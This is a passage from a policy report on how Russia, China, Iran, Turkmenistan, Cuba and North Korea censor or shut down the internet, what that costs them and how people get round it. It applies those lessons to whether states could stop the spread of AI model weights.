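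Roskomnadzor's hotline received more than 46,000 complaints, and 150 organisations filed complaints about collateral damage. One property company sued, estimating that it lost about 5 million roubles when its website was blocked for ten days. Ermoshina and Musiani found that the block also made some business owners political for the first time. One internet provider said that friends who ran a family shop online were reading about VPNs within a week of losing their site.

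Roskomnadzor also depended on others to carry out the ban. Many small internet providers refused to block Telegram or only pretended to, and Apple and Google declined to remove it from their app stores, according to the encyclopedia article *Blocking of Telegram in Russia*. In May 2018 Evdokimov exploited flaws in the blocklist to spell "Digital Resistance" in Morse code on a public graph of blocked addresses. The regulator then removed expired domain names from the list, and the number of blocked addresses fell from 15 million to 11 million.

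By the time Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on June 18, 2020, it was blocking only about 650,000 addresses. *In memoriam* (Pigman, 2020) recounts that Telegram's Russian audience had grown from about 15 million to 30 million. The ban may have slowed that growth, but it clearly didn't stop Russians from using the app. The foreign ministry and Roskomnadzor's own head had both stayed on Telegram.

Meduza (2020) reported that Roskomnadzor justified its decision to lift the ban on Telegram by praising Pavel Durov's readiness to fight terrorism and extremism. That doesn't explain the timing well, because Durov had offered in late 2018 to hand over the addresses and phone numbers of terrorist suspects. Pigman points to a bill in parliament that would have lifted the ban anyway. Its sponsors argued that the state was using Telegram to inform people about the coronavirus and that an unenforceable ban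 damaged the state's prestige.

### The second attempt

Russia's more recent campaign has been more effective. Telegram's daily reach in Russia fell by 50 per cent between January and May 2026, according to BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026). Some of that drop may have other causes. Antipov (2026) reports in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* that Russians were spending less time online in general, partly because of restrictions on mobile internet. Discord's audience grew over the same months, though Russia has blocked it too.

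Unlike in 2018, Roskomnadzor could now block through its own TSPU boxes instead of relying on reluctant providers. It also targeted the tools people used to get round the block. Users of Amnezia, Paper VPN and other services reported technical problems, which Радио Свобода's *Роскомнадзор затруднил работу популярных VPN-сервисов* attributes to the regulator. Telega, a popular app that let Russians reach Telegram despite the block, announced that it would close on July 1, 2026, after being removed from Apple's App Store (CNews' *Приложение «Телега», позволявшее официально обходить блокировку Telegram, закрывается* (2026)).

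Russians also had an alternative in the MAX messenger. Oleg Matveichev, a member of parliament who blames Telegram for its own troubles, told a radio station in October that Telegram's traffic kept falling even though many people used VPNs. He attributed this to the inconvenience and to MAX, which he said had 90 million daily users (Говорит Москва's *В Госдуме констатировали «неуклонное падение» рейтингов Telegram* (2026)). Two weeks later, CNews reported in the headline of *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) that WhatsApp's Russian audience was growing for the first time since the blocks and that Telegram was keeping pace. It's too early to say whether the new block will hold.

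The Russian state is again accepting a lot of collateral damage. Internet interruptions have driven people back to cash and paper maps, and even pro-war reporters and regional governors have objected, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026).

### Buying a way out of China

Chinese censors have been good at finding any tool that becomes popular. VPN Gate, a free service launched in March 2013, quickly attracted more than 5,000 users in China, and the Great Firewall blocked its website and central list of servers three days after the launch. Lantern, another provider, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later, according to Batke and Edelson.

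Many people now buy access from small illegal sellers called *airports*, a name that probably comes from the paper aeroplane in Shadowsocks' logo. Habib and colleagues surveyed people in China who get round the firewall, and received 1,667 valid responses between October 2024 and January 2025. Fifty-five per cent of respondents used airports, and the same share ran their own proxies (they could choose more than one answer). The sample is not nationally representative, because the researchers recruited through circumvention communities' online channels. Members of these communities are probably more skilled and motivated than most people who evade the firewall, let alone most Chinese internet users.

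Respondents who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month, compared with $4.60 for those who ran their own proxies. Customers usually pay through Alipay or WeChat Pay, Chinese payment apps that can identify them. Sellers try to disguise the income. One payment page, for example, was labelled as a liquor and tobacco shop.

The researchers found 3,431 active sales websites by searching Telegram channels and scanning the web. One seller may run several sites, and people in the trade told them there were perhaps several hundred operators. About 95 per cent of the sites used one of two free software packages, so starting an airport takes little skill, and a flaw in one package can expose the customers of hundreds of sellers at once.

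Habib and colleagues then bought subscriptions from 35 airports and tested them from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A customer connects to a server, usually inside China, that passes the traffic to a second server abroad. Sellers and online guides say the two servers are joined by private lines that are leased for international business traffic and bypass the firewall. The researchers couldn't confirm this from outside, but the speeds they measured were consistent with it. The median download speed through an airport was 132 megabits per second, about twice that of a direct connection to the same uncensored site. At the slowest hour of the day, the airports were almost ten times as fast.

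If the sellers are telling the truth about these lines, much of the detection at the border is irrelevant, because the firewall can't inspect traffic that doesn't pass through it. The state leaves private lines open because businesses need them. Domain fronting offered the same kind of protection, and like domain fronting, private lines depend on the consent of companies, in this case the carriers that lease them out.

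The authorities often take airports down, and many customers keep a spare subscription. The trade survives because other sellers remain, and it offers things people want every day, such as Netflix and ChatGPT. Of 15 airports still working in August 2025, 13 could reach ChatGPT, so for a few dollars a month customers could get past both the Chinese firewall and OpenAI's refusal to serve China. By comparison, five of eight well-known circumvention tools, including NordVPN and ExpressVPN, didn't work in China at all.

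Airports break the law, but they also carry out some of the censorship the state wants. The researchers tested the same 15 sellers on 368 websites that they considered likely targets, and at least one seller blocked 198 of them. Twelve sellers blocked sites linked to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and nine blocked news outlets. Some operators may share the government's views, and others may hope that the police will leave them alone if they block the most sensitive material.

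### What each side pays

The censor can also raise its opponents' costs without blocking anything. In 2015 Chinese censors flooded the servers of GreatFire, an anti-censorship group, with traffic. Tschantz and colleagues report that the main harm was a hosting bill of $30,000 a day.

Legal risk varies widely. Batke and Edelson write that most people who evade Chinese censorship never suffer serious harm, and that jail terms or fines of a million renminbi are extremely rare. But punishment is arbitrary, so nobody can judge the risk well. Sellers are easier targets, and local governments have prosecuted some with thousands of customers. Founders of large services can face charges too, as when the FSB charged Telegram's Pavel Durov in absentia with assisting terrorist activity in July 2026 (Коммерсантъ's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026)).

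| Cost | Users and toolmakers | Censor |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Median of $2.80 a month for airport-only users; up to $30,000 a day for a group under attack | Equipment and staff, plus damage to lawful business, which mostly falls on others |
| Skill | Little for an airport customer; a great deal for someone designing a new disguise | Little to block a known address; a great deal to recognise a new disguise, unless the state buys a ready-made system |
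| Legal risk | Rare but unpredictable for users; higher for sellers and founders | Lawsuits from businesses that a block harms |
| Reaction time | Moments to switch to a spare subscription; minutes to set up a new server | Under ten minutes for a Tor bridge in 2011; three days for VPN Gate in 2013 |

A censor's speed in blocking proxies matters less for model weights than for websites. Someone downloading weights needs a proxy only until the file is complete, while a reader of banned news needs one that keeps working. A terabyte of data, enough for a model of 2 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, costs a median of $16 on airport plans. At the median speed that Habib and colleagues measured, downloading it would take about 17 hours. A censor that took three days to block the proxy would be too late, and a faster one might only force the user to resume the download through another seller.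 Someone using a hosted model has to get past the block again for every session, which gives the censor and the provider many more chances to stop them.

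## Why does leaky censorship still work on most people, and when is that not enough?

Getting past the Great Firewall costs a few dollars a month, yet most Chinese internet users stay behind it. Batke and Edelson cite estimates that about 30 per cent evaded it in 2015 and 2018, and about 3 per cent in 2022. They warn that such estimates often rest on small samples or unexplained methods. A crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017 probably accounts for some of the fall. But even by the highest of these estimates, more than two-thirds of users don't evade the censors.

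### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, offers the best-known explanation in her book *Censored* (2018). She describes three ways to censor. Fear is the threat of punishment for reading or spreading something. Friction makes information take more time or money to reach. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people are distracted or confused.

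Roberts compares friction to a tax. A tax on sugar changes what people buy even though nearly everyone could afford to pay it. Similarly, people get around a block only if they value what is behind it more than the trouble of reaching it. Most people care little about any one foreign news article, so a slow page or a missing search result is enough to send them elsewhere. Friction works better when people have an alternative. One Chinese user, quoted by Batke and Edelson, tried to move a family chat to the encrypted app Signal. The user's mother disapproved of censorship, but the rest of her life was on WeChat, the dominant Chinese messaging app, and she saw no reason to switch.

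Friction also works because people may not notice it. Roberts said in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018) that friction and flooding redirect users without making the censorship obvious. A user who blames a bad connection has no reason to get angry or look for a VPN. In a 2015 survey that Batke and Edelson cite, about a fifth of Chinese internet users didn't know that foreign sites such as Google were inaccessible.

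On this account, the state doesn't need a firewall that stops everyone, because the leaks do it little harm. Journalists and activists will make the effort to get around the firewall, but there are few of them, and the state can intimidate them individually.

A comparison with Hong Kong, which was outside the firewall, suggests how much friction can reduce the use of a blocked site. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts estimated that in 2014 about 0.026 per cent of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day. In Hong Kong the figure was 1.7 per cent, about 65 times the mainland rate. The estimate is rough because they scaled it up from a sample of posts tagged with a location. Hong Kong also differs from the mainland in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

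### Free access for students in Beijing

If the cost of evasion were all that kept people from blocked news, they would start reading it once evasion became free. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. The tool recorded which foreign sites each student visited and for how long.

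Only 55 per cent of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it, despite repeated reminders. By contrast, when the researchers gave 100 students a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, 86 per cent activated it within a week.

Of the students who did actively use the tool, fewer than 5 per cent visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The researchers couldn't see what students read on those four, but total browsing didn't increase when politically sensitive stories broke.

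Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites, but the newsletters had almost no effect. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find through the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. Encouraged students were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool. During the quizzes, those who had activated it spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

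The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the rest of the experiment, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students who had received only the tool. That is substantial, since even paying subscribers in the United States averaged about 13 minutes. The encouraged students read more than twice as much as usual in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media did not cover. When their free subscription ended, about 23 per cent of them paid to renew it.

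Fear probably wasn't the main obstacle, because a few dollars would hardly persuade someone who expected to be punished. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of foreign news, though they can't rule out that the students kept reading out of habit. Yang also suggested in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that growing up with a blocked internet had played a part, as had Chinese alternatives that many people found good enough. Censorship had therefore reduced demand for foreign news as well as supply.

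The news didn't spread far by word of mouth either. If a student actively read foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In a simulation based on these results, giving many more students free tools would still have left most of them uninformed. But if every student had received both the tool and the encouragement, enough would have read and shared the news to inform the whole student population.

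The students were unusual because most came from one of China's top universities, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey. The experiment also began before the crackdown on VPNs. Still, it is strong evidence that low demand can keep people from blocked information even when access is free and easy.

### When people do climb the wall

China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Many mainland users had been posting there daily, and they reacted immediately. At one point, users of one online forum were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

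In a 2018 study, Hobbs and Roberts measured the effect of China's block of Instagram using a sample of posts tagged with mainland locations. The average number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, which means that 53 per cent got round the block. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the firewall to stay on Instagram, though the figure depends on guesses about how many users tag their location.

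Once people had a VPN, they could reach everything else the firewall blocked. On the day China blocked Instagram, the rate at which people there opened new Twitter accounts rose by more than 600 per cent. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts these new users followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Only about 1 per cent of their early posts mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3 per cent for established users, though the gap began to close by the second day. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown also gained readers. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which banning something makes people want it more. Instagram itself became less popular after the block, while sites China had banned years earlier became more popular.

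As an article from the Open Technology Fund points out, the same people could have downloaded a VPN at any time, but did so only when they lost a site they were used to. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, the blocked site is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. Habit also matters, because the people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left. China had blocked Google more gradually, slowing it down for years before cutting it off completely in 2014.

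People may also start evading censorship because they suddenly need information, even if the state has blocked nothing new. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) examines the weeks after Wuhan locked down on January 23, 2020. The number of accounts posting to Twitter in Chinese from mainland locations rose by about 40 per cent, then settled about 10 per cent above its earlier level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still twice its earlier level a month later.

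The newcomers also read about subjects other than the virus. By the end of the lockdown, independent Chinese journalists and political bloggers had gained 3.6 times as many mainland followers as they otherwise would have. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about the country's past leaders rose 42 per cent relative to the rest of the site. Views of the equivalent pages in German and Italian, which no censor was blocking, rose about 20 per cent, and views of those in Persian and Russian fell.

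Chang and colleagues roughly estimate that the crisis brought 320,000 new users to Twitter. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of China's internet users, so the firewall still largely prevented mass use, even during a pandemic. The increase matters to the government mainly because about nine in ten of the newcomers were still following political accounts a year later.

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) found that Google searches for circumvention tools spiked in Pakistan after two rounds of blocking. But people who search for a tool may never install it, and search data fall far short of showing that censorship is futile.

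### What carries over to AI models

If a government suddenly blocked a hosted model that millions of people used for work every day, it would create much the same conditions as the Instagram block. People would learn to evade the block to keep using that model and could then reach others, including some with fewer safeguards. A government that gradually slowed the service and had a good substitute ready would probably provoke less evasion.

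A ban on published weights would have a different effect, because people who already have the file would keep it when the download page disappears, so they would have no need to rush for a VPN. If the government announced the ban in advance, people would more likely rush to download copies before it took effect, in case they needed them later.

Most people have little reason to want weights, because a hosted model does the same work without an expensive machine. If a government made the files harder to find, it could probably keep most casual users from running them, for the same reason that most of the Beijing students didn't read foreign news. That would help stop people with little skill from using models without safeguards. It would do less to stop companies from depending on foreign models, because a company that saves money by running one has a continuing reason to put up with the inconvenience.

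Friction deters the least motivated people first, so the people who keep trying are those who want the information most. Habib and colleagues' survey respondents spent a median of $4.30 a month on circumvention, but one paid several thousand dollars a month to lease a direct fibre link from the mainland to Hong Kong. Censorship can still work when one reader this determined gets through, but control over model weights fails if one equally determined person supplies them to others.

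The firewall's designers accepted such failures from the start. Batke and Edelson's *The Future of the Locknet* describes a "good enough" system that blocks traffic according to how likely it is to be forbidden, and so lets some forbidden traffic through. The weak effect on roommates suggests that news also loses detail as people pass it on. But a file of model weights stays identical to the original however many times it is copied.

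### One success among a hundred attempts

The earlier example of 500 attempts showed that a control can stop nearly everyone and still let a file out. As a second illustration, suppose that 40 per cent of people in a country of 50 million would use a certain model if it were freely available, and that friction cuts this to 4 per cent. The number of users falls from 20 million to 2 million. A censor would consider that a success, and so would a government that wanted to limit the country's dependence on the model.

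Now suppose that 100 groups want a dangerous model and the control gives each a 5 per cent chance of getting it. The control stops 95 per cent of them, which is a better rate than the 90 per cent reduction in mass use. But the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.4 per cent. In general, with *n* groups that each have a chance *p*, it is

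1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To keep the overall risk down to 5 per cent, the government would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.05 per cent, a hundredth of what it was.

Nobody has measured *n* or *p* for a dangerous model. The result also assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, that they are equally skilled and that one success is enough to cause the harm. The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

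| Illustrative case | Groups | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 99.4% |
| Few groups want the model | 5 | 5% | 22.6% |
| All the groups are unskilled | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Few groups, all unskilled | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Ten suppliers, each the only source for ten groups | 100 | 5% | 40.1% |
| One supplier is the only source for every group | 100 | 5% | 5% |
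| Only one in ten groups that get the file can do harm with it | 100 | 0.5% | 39.4% for harm |

If the people who would misuse a model are few or unskilled, friction can achieve much of what a government wants. Someone who gives up when the first download link fails is no harder to stop than a student who never activates a free VPN. But it is dangerous to apply an average drawn from such people to a group that includes a professional criminal gang.

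Unequal skill makes the government's position worse if the average chance of success stays the same. Suppose ten of the 100 groups have a 41 per cent chance each and the other 90 have a 1 per cent chance each. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one group succeeds rises from 99.4 to 99.8 per cent. In the extreme case, five groups are certain to succeed and 95 are certain to fail, so the control stops 95 per cent of the groups but never contains the model.

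The assumption that groups succeed or fail independently matters most when they rely on the same source. If all 100 depend on one supplier, either all of them get the model or none does. If that supplier has a 5 per cent chance of staying in business, the expected number of successes is still five, but the chance of any success falls from 99.4 to 5 per cent. A government therefore gains a lot by closing a source that many groups share, unless they can easily switch to another, as China's airport customers do. Sharing the model with each other helps the groups, because the first to succeed can supply the other 99.

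Getting the file may also not be enough to do harm. A group still needs suitable chips and the skill to use the model for its purpose, and a careless group may attract police attention first. If only one in ten groups that obtain the file can do serious harm with it, the chance of such harm is 39.4 per cent, provided the groups don't pass it on. Some harms also grow with the number of people involved. If the worry is widespread petty fraud, friction that keeps the number of groups with the model to five instead of 100 prevents most of the harm.

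The calculation also leaves out time. If each group has a 5 per cent chance of success per year, spread evenly over the year, the first of 100 groups would get the model after about ten weeks on average. With ten groups, the average wait would be about two years. A two-year delay could be valuable even if the model eventually got out, because software companies could use the time to fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

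## What does near-total control cost the state that imposes it?

Friction leaves gaps, and a government that can't accept any has to impose much stricter controls. Iran, Russia, Turkmenistan and North Korea have each gone further than China in some respect. Their experience shows how much a state has to give up to close most of the gaps, and which ones stay open.

### Iran's shutdowns

Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state-controlled carrier, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). The government can therefore cut the country off by giving orders to very few organisations. It has also built a domestic internet, the National Information Network, so that banks and ride-hailing apps can keep working when the foreign connection is down.

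Iran's government has changed its method several times. In November 2019 Iranian networks withdrew their routing announcements, the messages that tell the rest of the internet how to reach them. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from Georgia Tech's monitoring project IODA, calls this a "blunt force" tool. During the 2022 protests the government cut only mobile networks, at night, for about 100 hours in total, and left fixed lines running to limit the damage. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, it filtered traffic at the gateway, but many Iranians still used VPNs to reach the outside internet.

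On January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's authorities cut almost all communications. International traffic fell nearly to zero in a little over two hours. According to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), they also cut the domestic network, landlines and the "white SIM cards" that normally give officials and other favoured users unfiltered access. The near-total cut lasted about ten days. A second shutdown began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until May 26. The monitoring group NetBlocks put its length at 88 days.

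*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured both shutdowns from outside, using daily scans by Censys, a company that looks for machines that answer on the public internet. Censys could see about 935,000 machines in Iran before the first shutdown and only 10,000 to 11,000 in late March. Many of those still visible belonged to the mobile operators' core systems, the state backbone and TIC. TIC now left the routes in place and discarded the packets, so more than 80 per cent of Iran's address blocks stayed in the global routing tables throughout, and anyone who monitored only the routes would have missed the shutdown.

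The scans were misleading too. After each reopening, Censys counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns. The researchers sent their own probes and got replies even from addresses that no machine can have, because equipment at Iran's gateway was forging replies. The higher count therefore didn't mean that Iran's connections had improved.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that no circumvention tool that relied on the ordinary network could work that month, although Filterwatch heard of minor successes with a few proxies. People turned to Starlink, a satellite internet service that is illegal in Iran. Activists had helped smuggle in about 50,000 terminals since 2022, and some owners shared their connections with neighbours. The government jammed the signal, and some areas lost up to 80 per cent of packets, but in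 others the service worked almost normally. At 50 megabits per second, one working terminal could download a terabyte of model weights in under two days.

A deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, admitted in September that the state could not switch off Starlink. He said that if it spread widely, the government would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) points out that a power cut would also stop hospitals and water pumps, while Starlink terminals with batteries might keep working. It interprets the statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

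### Paying for exceptions

Iran's government could not keep everyone offline for long, so from January 18 it allowed selected foreign services, starting with Google Search. Aceto and colleagues report that by late January the allowlist also included ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The government apparently thought that its people needed a foreign hosted model, even while it was blocking most of the internet.

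Iran also made exceptions for selected people. Merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce could apply for access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed address for their connection and signed a pledge not to misuse it. During the second shutdown, state-backed telecoms companies sold a package called Internet Pro to approved businesses. In Arab News' *After months of blackout, Iran gives Internet to select few*, one customer said the package let him use WhatsApp and Telegram, but he still needed a VPN for Instagram and YouTube. Each approved user is a possible leak, which is presumably one reason for the identity checks.

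Estimates of what the shutdowns cost are rough. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) explains its method most clearly. It multiplies Iran's economic output, about $1.02 billion a day, by the digital economy's official share of about 4 per cent, which gives a loss of about $41 million a day. The method assumes that a shutdown destroys the entire digital economy, which overstates the loss because many domestic services kept running for most of the second shutdown. It also assumes that a shutdown harms nothing else, which understates the loss because ordinary shops and factories use the internet too.

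Afshin Kolahi, of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, then doubled the figure to include indirect losses. Reports differ on the estimate that another industry official, Abbas Ashtiani, gave the state news agency IRNA in April. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* puts it at $10 million to $15 million a day, while bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) puts it at $30 million to $35 million. Both give a total of about $1 billion for some 50 days, or about $20 million a day, which falls outside both daily ranges.

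These estimates range from about 1 to 8 per cent of Iran's daily output, or roughly $0.9 billion to $7 billion over 88 days. None convincingly separates the effects of the shutdown from those of the war, but they suggest that isolating a country costs far more than blocking a few popular sites. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* cites a report that put the cost of blocking Instagram and of periodic disruptions in the 17 months after the 2022 protests at $1.6 billion, or about $3 million a day.

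Filterwatch believes the cost helped to end the January shutdown, along with unrest at home and diplomatic pressure. In May, First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref said that blocking all access was not a sustainable answer to misuse (The National, 2026). The government then reopened the international connection but kept many sites blocked. A cybersecurity expert told DW that sales of Internet Pro appeared to be continuing.

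### Russia's mobile allowlists

Russia's internet shutdowns have mostly affected mobile service, one region at a time. Officials say the cuts protect against drones. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) thinks the government also wants to stop people from sharing news about the war or organising protests. In many places, phones can still reach services on the digital ministry's allowlist, such as banks and government websites.

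Russia's emergency restrictions on mobile internet have become routine. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports that only 30.5 per cent of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, ran without restrictions in July 2026. The figure comes from the network-monitoring company Vigo, which analysed about a billion sessions.

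A shutdown in Moscow lasted nearly three weeks in March. Card terminals and cash machines failed, and in some districts even the approved services stopped working. One woman told The Moscow Times (2026) that she could order a taxi over her home Wi-Fi, but then had to walk around for half an hour looking for the driver.

Her home Wi-Fi worked because the authorities had left fixed connections running. Cutting mobile internet therefore seriously harms taxi drivers and couriers but would hardly inconvenience someone downloading model weights, who would use a fixed line anyway.

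Several sources, including OSW and Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026), put the cost of the blackouts to Moscow's businesses at about 1 billion roubles ($12 million) a day. These estimates are probably not independent. A telecoms source had told the newspaper Kommersant that five days of disruption cost 3 billion to 5 billion roubles, or 600 million to 1 billion a day. The Internet Protection Society, a Russian campaign group, also estimated 1 billion a day for intermittent cuts, but put the cost of mobile outages at their peak at 4.8 billion (both figures from The Moscow Times, April 2026).

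The VPN review company Top10VPN estimated that the whole country lost $12.5 billion in 2025 and counted 37,166 hours of shutdowns, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the count must add together simultaneous shutdowns in different regions. The dollar figure also includes losses from slowed connections and blocked social networks. National estimates like this usually come from formulas that assume how much output depends on the internet, and they can easily count a purchase as lost when the customer pays in cash or comes back the next day.

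### Turkmenistan's blocked addresses

Turkmenistan stays connected to the global internet but blocks a huge share of it. The exile news site turkmen.news has reported that the state at times blocked well over a billion of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. Outsiders can't easily check that number, because few people inside the country can safely run tests.

*Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (Nourin et al., 2023) describes a way to test from abroad which website names the country blocks. Turkmenistan's filters also react to incoming traffic, so the researchers sent requests for 15.5 million names into the country and watched for interference. The filters blocked more than 122,000 of them. Many of the rules were too broad, because a rule that matches a short piece of text blocks every name containing it. The researchers identified about 6,000 rules that together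 would block 5.4 million unrelated names. They also found five ways to get past the filters by altering packets.

There is no good estimate of the economic cost. It's probably small by international standards, because the country's economy depends largely on gas exports and only 38 per cent of its six million people were online at the time of the study. A country with thousands of software companies and online shops would lose much more from the same rules.

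### Files that travel by hand

Network control also doesn't stop people from carrying data on disks. In Cuba, where home internet was rare and expensive for years, people get much of their entertainment from *El Paquete Semanal*, "the weekly package". Each week, organisers compile about a terabyte of films, television series, music, apps and magazines. Couriers carry copies around the island on hard drives, and local sellers charge a small fee to copy the folders each customer wants. The weights of a very large model would also take up about a terabyte.

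The Cuban government has mostly tolerated the package. Its organisers generally leave out politics and pornography to avoid trouble, much as some Chinese airport sellers block sites that might annoy the police.

North Korea doesn't tolerate such exchanges, so it controls the computers as well as the network. Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, two German security researchers, analysed its Red Star operating system and presented their findings in December 2015. The system secretly marks documents and media files, including unopened files on a USB stick that someone plugs in. Each mark contains the encrypted serial number of the computer's hard disk. When the file moves to another computer, that computer can add its own mark, so police who seize a copy can work out whose computers it has passed through. If users tamper with the system's core files, the computer restarts.

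A year later the same researchers and a colleague described a stricter system on a North Korean tablet called Woolim. The tablet opens a file only if it carries a valid digital signature. The government makes these signatures with a secret key, and the tablet checks them with a matching public key. Changing even one byte of a file invalidates its signature. The tablet also signs files that its owner creates, such as photographs, but other tablets don't accept that signature, so friends can't swap films even if they own the same model.

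A state could in principle apply the same check to model weights, so that a computer loaded only approved files. But the check works only on machines that run the state's software, which smuggled laptops and old video players don't. North Korea therefore backs it up with house searches and extreme punishments. A 2020 law punishes watching South Korean films with forced labour and allows the death penalty for some who distribute them. Even so, foreign films have circulated there for years. *A Quiet Opening* (Kretchun and Kim, 2012) reports that almost half of the North Korean refugees and travellers surveyed in 2010 had watched a foreign DVD while living in the country. The survey predates the new law and the tablet, and it is hard to know how much they have reduced the trade.

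### Why China stops short

China has the equipment to impose an allowlist nationwide, and Batke and Edelson mention anecdotal reports that one city tried it for a time. The national government hasn't done so because its companies and laboratories need foreign customers, suppliers and software. Instead, it lets selected people and organisations through. Companies can use state-approved VPNs and leased international lines, and a trusted researcher may get reliable access to GitHub.

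These exemptions depend on who the user is, and keeping track of so many categories of users costs money. A member of Shanghai's legislature suggested opening up the internet in whole free-trade zones, financial districts and universities, but a Party-affiliated newspaper soon removed the proposal from its website. If airport sellers use leased business lines, as they say, the exemptions also reach people who were not meant to have them.

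Batke and Edelson nevertheless expect Chinese censorship to last, because the state controls both the infrastructure and the companies. It owns or influences the equipment that carries domestic traffic, and it has kept the number of connections to the outside world fairly small. Foreign groups that offer circumvention tools have no comparable physical access. The state also makes companies do much of the censoring at their own expense. Apple, for example, keeps VPNs out of its Chinese app store, the only place iPhone users there can get apps. Chinese platforms benefit from the bans on their foreign rivals. Language models are making censorship cheaper, because they can review posts in context with fewer human staff.

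The state also saves money by acting early. When a new technique began to hide the names of the sites people visited, China blocked all traffic that used it while few websites had adopted it, so the block did little damage.

This convincingly explains how a state can keep censoring most people for decades, though the system is sustainable partly because it lets some traffic through.

### What a state under the rule of law would have to accept

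Democracies do shut down the internet, and India has done so many times. But in 2020 its Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the government could not suspend access indefinitely and had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. A democracy that copied Iran's method to stop the spread of a model would have to persuade a court that cutting off millions of people was proportionate. It would also have more to lose than Iran. By ASL19's method, a country whose digital economy makes up a tenth of its output would lose a tenth of each day's output during a shutdown.

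An allowlist would do less immediate damage, but officials would have to decide which foreign sites every company, newspaper and university could use, give reasons for each refusal, and defend those reasons on appeal. A list short enough to manage would probably leave out many lawful sites, while a longer one would include file-sharing and cloud services that could carry the weights.

Blocking IP addresses in bulk, as Turkmenistan does, would lead many innocent people to bring legal claims. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a man whose website became inaccessible because it shared an IP address with a banned site. If a government blocked a large cloud company's addresses to stop one file, thousands of the company's customers might have similar claims.

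Controlling what people can run on their own devices would require the deepest changes. Anyone who can write and run their own programs can write one that opens an unsigned file, so the state would have to restrict programming itself, along with imported computers and free operating systems. It would then have to search homes and offices for machines that broke the rules, often without reason to suspect the owner. Milder versions are possible. Zhang and Sastry describe an app that China's police launched in 2021 to warn users about suspected scams. The app could read call records, and although it was officially voluntary, some local governments pressured residents to install it. Such an app would do little to stop someone who kept model weights on a computer without it.

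China's mix of business exemptions and pressure on companies would be the easiest for democracies to copy, since they already license some activities and order platforms to remove some content. But Chinese companies often censor more than the law clearly requires because they fear officials they can't effectively challenge in court. Companies in a democracy would contest vague orders in independent courts, so the government would have to specify which files and services to block.

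## Could a network recognise and stop a transfer of weights?

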